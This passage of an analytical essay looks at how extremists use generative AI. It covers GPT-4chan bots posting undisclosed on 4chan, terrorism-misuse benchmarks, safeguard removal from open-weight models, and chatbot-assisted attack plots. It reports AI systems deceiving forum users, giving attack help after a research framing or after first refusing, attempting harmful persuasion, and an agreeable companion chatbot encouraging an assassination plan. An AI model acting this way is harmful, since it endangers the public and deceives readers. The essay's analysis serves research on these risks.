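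The researchers analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the change was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. They chose that comparison because the site had slowed in the two months before the change, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as their staff. AI probably helped with choosing stories, translating them and giving neutral reports the desired slant. It can hardly have helped by replacing writers, because copying an article already takes almost no time.

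Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a broader range of topics. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method also used in CTEC's GPT-2 study, to estimate the share $p_i$ of each of 28 topics in an article, and calculated the article's entropy, $H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$. Entropy is zero if an article has a single topic and rises as it mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures variety within articles, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero despite covering all 28. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth.

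To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and included 880 participants in the analysis. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims well above the baseline. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website about equally credible whichever period the articles came from. So the operators could publish far more without an obvious loss of persuasiveness. Most of these articles, however, served to make the site look like a real newspaper so that it could pass off a smaller number of invented stories. Tens of thousands of people repeated one such story on social media, about the Ukrainian president buying yachts.

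An experiment on repeated messages comes closer to the conspiracy theories in CTEC's tests. People tend to believe a claim more when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns exploit this by posting the same message from many accounts, as #StopTheSteal did with the false claim that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT reword such messages so that they looked like the work of different people. The reworded posts increased readers' impression that many others accepted the false narrative, while identical posts did not. On most other measures the two kinds of post differed little. The results for persuasion are mixed, but they support McGuffie and Newhouse's idea that synthetic posts could make a movement look larger than it is.

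### The gap between agreement and radicalization

None of these experiments measured radicalization, which CTEC uses to mean a growing commitment to violent extremism. Believing that Saudi Arabia is paying for a wall is not such a commitment, and even a reader who accepts a conspiracy theory may not act on it.

An experiment that tried to make people ready to commit violence would be indefensible, so direct evidence is unlikely to come from one. Researchers could study milder effects, such as whether volunteers who spend several weeks in a synthetic forum come to feel loyal to a fictional group or more tolerant of threats against its rivals. McGuffie and Newhouse proposed testing forums full of synthetic text, which would have been a start if the tests had included readers.

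Individual cases offer some evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Baele's 2026 chapter describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II on Christmas Day 2021 after intense conversations with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. Baele thinks the chatbot contributed to Chail's resolve. No extremist group had built it or given it an ideology to promote, but its makers had designed it to be agreeable to users. This one case cannot show what Chail would have done without the chatbot, but it suggests that a long, private and agreeable conversation may matter more than the volume of posts on a forum. Neither CTEC's samples nor the propaganda surveys tested the effect of such conversations.

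## Did unsafeguarded copies and mass-produced propaganda follow?

Models like GPT-3 became available without OpenAI's safeguards within about two years of the paper. In documented cases, extremists have since used AI mostly to make images and videos or to plan attacks. Few cases involve the mass-produced text that McGuffie and Newhouse expected.

### Copies of GPT-3

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, formed in 2020 to reproduce GPT-3. In June 2021 it published GPT-J, a smaller model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J was open-weight, meaning anyone with enough computing power could download, run and alter it. In July 2022 an international research project called BigScience published BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. BLOOM's license banned harmful uses but could not prevent them.

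Few extremists could have run BLOOM, because it needed several expensive graphics processors. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA and reported that the version with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. Meta meant to share LLaMA only with approved researchers, but somebody leaked the files within about a week. A group with modest means could therefore have had its own equivalent of GPT-3 two and a half years after the warning.

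By then Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who makes YouTube videos, had already released a model onto a forum full of extremists. He fine-tuned GPT-J on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that Fortune (2022) called a hub for conspiracy theories, racism and sexism. In 2022 he used bots to post the output of this model, GPT-4chan, on the same board without revealing that they were bots. They posted more than 15,000 replies in one day, over 10% of all posts on /pol/ that day, according to The Next Web. Kilcher made some changes and ran them for another day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

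Flooding a busy forum unnoticed is much harder than writing one convincing post. Many of the bots' individual posts fooled readers, but The Gradient reports that users, confused at first, soon concluded from the frequency of posting that they were dealing with a bot. About ten bots wrote those 15,000 posts, so each averaged roughly one a minute, day and night. If each had written 20 posts a day, which might pass for a keen human user, the ten would have supplied just over 0.1% of the board's traffic. Reaching 10% at that pace would take about 750 bots, each of which would have to look like a different person.

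Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford led researchers in condemning the experiment, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. Kilcher had also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face took it down but could not take back copies people had already downloaded.

GPT-4chan showed that one person could build most of what McGuffie and Newhouse had described. But it provides little evidence about radicalization, because Kilcher had no movement to recruit for and the regulars on /pol/ were already used to reading such posts.

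### Would ordinary models refuse?

Extremists may also get help from ordinary chatbots, which would make an unsafeguarded copy unnecessary. In July 2026 the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, on terrorist misuse. The researchers put single questions in English to 27 leading models and graded nearly 2,500 responses (*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026). The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

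The models complied with 17% of requests when a harmful aim was stated, and with 42% when the same requests were presented as research. DW described this as an increase from 32%, but that figure was the share of all responses that gave usable help, which is a different measure. Each version of the requests drew roughly 800 responses, so the 25-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison between models is less certain. Each gave only about 90 responses, so chance alone could move a model's refusal rate by up to ten percentage points either way. Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Publishing a model's files evidently didn't determine how well it refused, at least while its safeguards remained in place.

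These questions were mostly about help with attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about propaganda. The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on some other weapons, which suggests that developers have focused on the best-known dangers. They may have given propaganda less attention, but a test about weapons can't show that.

A larger run in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Fichten's *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains that a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. A model that gives such an answer to 1% of mass-casualty questions would have a 63% chance of failing if asked 100 of them ($1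 - 0.99^{100}$). This strict standard makes sense for weapons, where a single answer could contribute to many deaths, but a single propaganda post does far less harm.

Two benchmarks from 2025 come closer to what McGuffie and Newhouse tested. One of them, XGUARD, contains 3,840 prompts drawn from sources such as social media and news. It grades the extremist content of each response from 0 to 4 by how dangerous it is, whereas a safe-or-unsafe label would treat a hateful slogan and instructions for violence alike. The researchers tested six popular models and found gaps in their safeguards. They also found that stronger defenses restricted what the models could legitimately say.

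The Attempt to Persuade Eval, by Kowal and colleagues, tests whether a model will try to talk someone into a harmful belief or act. The topics include conspiracy theories and joining a terrorist group. One model plays the persuader and another plays the person being persuaded. They talk for several turns, and a further model judges whether the persuader tried to persuade. Many models, both open-weight and closed, frequently did. The results don't show whether these attempts would work on a real person, because a model played that role. But they suggest that a propagandist can often get persuasive text from a model whose safeguards are still in place.

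Safeguards on open-weight models are even less durable. People have removed them from many of these models, and the resulting versions comply with almost every request.

### What extremists have made

In VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky compare how four kinds of extremist use AI: jihadists, the extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and networks that promote violence for nihilistic reasons. They report that all four used it to create and edit images and videos. Jihadists largely avoided gore, which might alert moderators, and human faces, which their doctrine forbids them to depict. They preferred lions, horses and masked fighters, often with religious songs.

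The extreme right made more jokes. One image put the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle, and images of this type usually showed how many people the attacker had murdered. Some of the extreme right's AI images received many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok. According to the second part of Czerwinsky and Macdonald's (2026) article, much of this material escapes moderation because the rules tend to focus on obvious names, slogans and direct incitement.

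Younger supporters of jihadist groups have also turned to jokes and popular formats. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes how they insert jihadist ideologues and attackers into ordinary AI templates, such as dance videos and fan-style edits. They also make cartoon versions of official propaganda.

This propaganda is easy to make, and there seems to be plenty of it. But McGuffie and Newhouse worried about synthetic posts that readers would take for the sincere views of fellow members. People will share a cartoon of a dancing terrorist if it is funny or shocking enough, even if they can tell how it was made.

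Documented uses of synthetic text are fewer. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, reviewed known cases for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. ISIS supporters had used AI to translate or repackage material from the group's weekly newspaper. A 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used AI to draft a manifesto. That case resembles CTEC's manifesto tests, but it involved a single document rather than mass production.

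Wells lists no real forum filled with synthetic text, of the kind McGuffie and Newhouse wanted to test, and treats large-scale posting by bots as a future risk. GPT-4chan came fairly close, but at its busiest it wrote only about a tenth of one board's posts for a day. A well-run synthetic forum would be hard to recognize, so its absence from Wells's review is weak evidence that none exists.

The same problem affects estimates of how much propaganda is synthetic. One analysis that Wells cites found AI-generated content in only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. The true figure could be higher, especially for text, because analysts can count only what they recognize as AI-generated, and a paragraph of text is harder to recognize than a strange-looking picture.

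### Help with planning

The most serious cases involve people who asked chatbots for help with violence, a use that McGuffie and Newhouse did not test. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Its researchers examined twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. They focused on operational uses but acknowledged that many militants and sympathizers already use AI for propaganda.

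Tech Against Terrorism keeps a wider count that includes other mass violence. It has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with operations, linked to more than 70 deaths. These links don't show that the attackers would have failed without AI. Wells found no public case by September 2025 in which AI had supplied a capability that would have been hard to get otherwise.

Organized groups have adopted AI too. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to ADF Magazine, she found that Boko Haram and the local branch of ISIS had specialized units and internal training for AI, and used it to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. This is much more systematic than a teenager using a chatbot, although the findings depend partly on what former members remember and choose to tell.

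There is little sign so far that extremists needed unsafeguarded copies for any of this. The groups in Juelich's study used well-known services such as ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. The Express Tribune reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists or extremists using the models it tested in October, apart from one extremist chatbot. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a possible exception, a user in a pro-ISIS chat who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. There may be more such cases, because people who run a model on their own computers leave few traces.

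### How much difference does it make?

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in CTC Sentinel in May 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They accepted that producing extremist text is now easy, which is most of what CTEC's experiments showed, but doubted that the text has much effect on anyone.

Part of their argument is that AI lets everyone produce more, including people who campaign against terrorism, but readers have no more time than before. If extremists write $E$ posts and everyone else writes $O$, extremist posts make up a share $E/(E+O)$ of what a reader picking at random will see. Multiplying both numbers by ten doesn't change that share. Extremists gain only if they increase their output faster than others do, or get better at reaching receptive people.

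That is a good argument about open platforms, but it is weaker for the private forums that worried McGuffie and Newhouse. Members of a closed forum see only what its operators allow, so competition from everyone else's posts hardly matters there. Getting people to join would still be difficult.

Glazzard and colleagues add that people ignore most messages and filter the rest through their existing beliefs and relationships. They regard radicalization as a messy social process that nobody has shown how to automate, and they know of no good evidence that synthetic propaganda has increased or sped up recruitment. McGuffie and Newhouse also saw radicalization as social, but feared that a model could imitate the contact between people. So the two groups disagree about whether an imitation would work, and neither has tested it on a forum's actual members.

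Extremists may also have their own reasons to avoid AI. Baele and Brace identified two in their 2024 report for VOX-Pol. A group that relies on AI may lose legitimacy with its supporters ("legitimacy hazard"), and its material or the people behind it may come to seem inauthentic ("authenticity depletion"). Glazzard and colleagues find the two hard to tell apart, which seems fair, since supporters who learn that a program wrote a sermon might object on both grounds. They expect the problem to be worst for jihadists, who value recognized religious authority and are unlikely to grant it to an algorithm.

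The dancing cartoons are some evidence against this, because the young people who make and share them don't seem to mind how they were made. An English-language magazine of ISIS's Khorasan branch has also encouraged its readers to use AI tools. But supporters could easily accept AI in a meme or a translation and still reject it in a religious ruling.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, replied in the same journal in July. Hadley agreed with nearly all of the skeptics' reasoning but drew a different conclusion. If terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, then a model without safeguards on a private computer suits them very well. It requires no account, and no company can monitor it or cut off access. Hadley was most concerned about people who radicalize themselves, because a long conversation with a chatbot might remove their doubts or make them feel that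 someone takes their plans seriously. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes how the Christchurch Call Foundation has since begun to study this risk by testing how 11 chatbots respond to people with grievances.

Hadley's reply is stronger on availability than on effect, because a model can be cheap and private and still write propaganda that nobody cares about. Hadley also points out that prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier. This delay matters for attack planning, which can stay hidden until an arrest, but less for propaganda, which has to reach readers to be of any use. People who monitor extremist channels should notice a large increase in posts even if they can't tell which ones a model wrote.

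Wells found little evidence of such a surge, or that AI propaganda affected its audience more than older propaganda did. In one prominent experiment, ISIS's Khorasan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but the bulletins did not become an established method. The article is now over a year old, and the 2026 reports suggest that at least images and videos have spread further since.

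The slow start is odd, because organized criminals took up AI quickly for fraud and other crimes. Many of the tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill can't explain much of the difference. Wells also doubts that platforms are removing AI-generated propaganda but missing the ordinary kind. Ideology may discourage some groups, and others may be satisfied with their existing methods. Criminals also get quicker feedback, because a fraudster soon learns whether a fake voice has brought in money, while a propagandist may never find out whether synthetic posts persuaded anyone.
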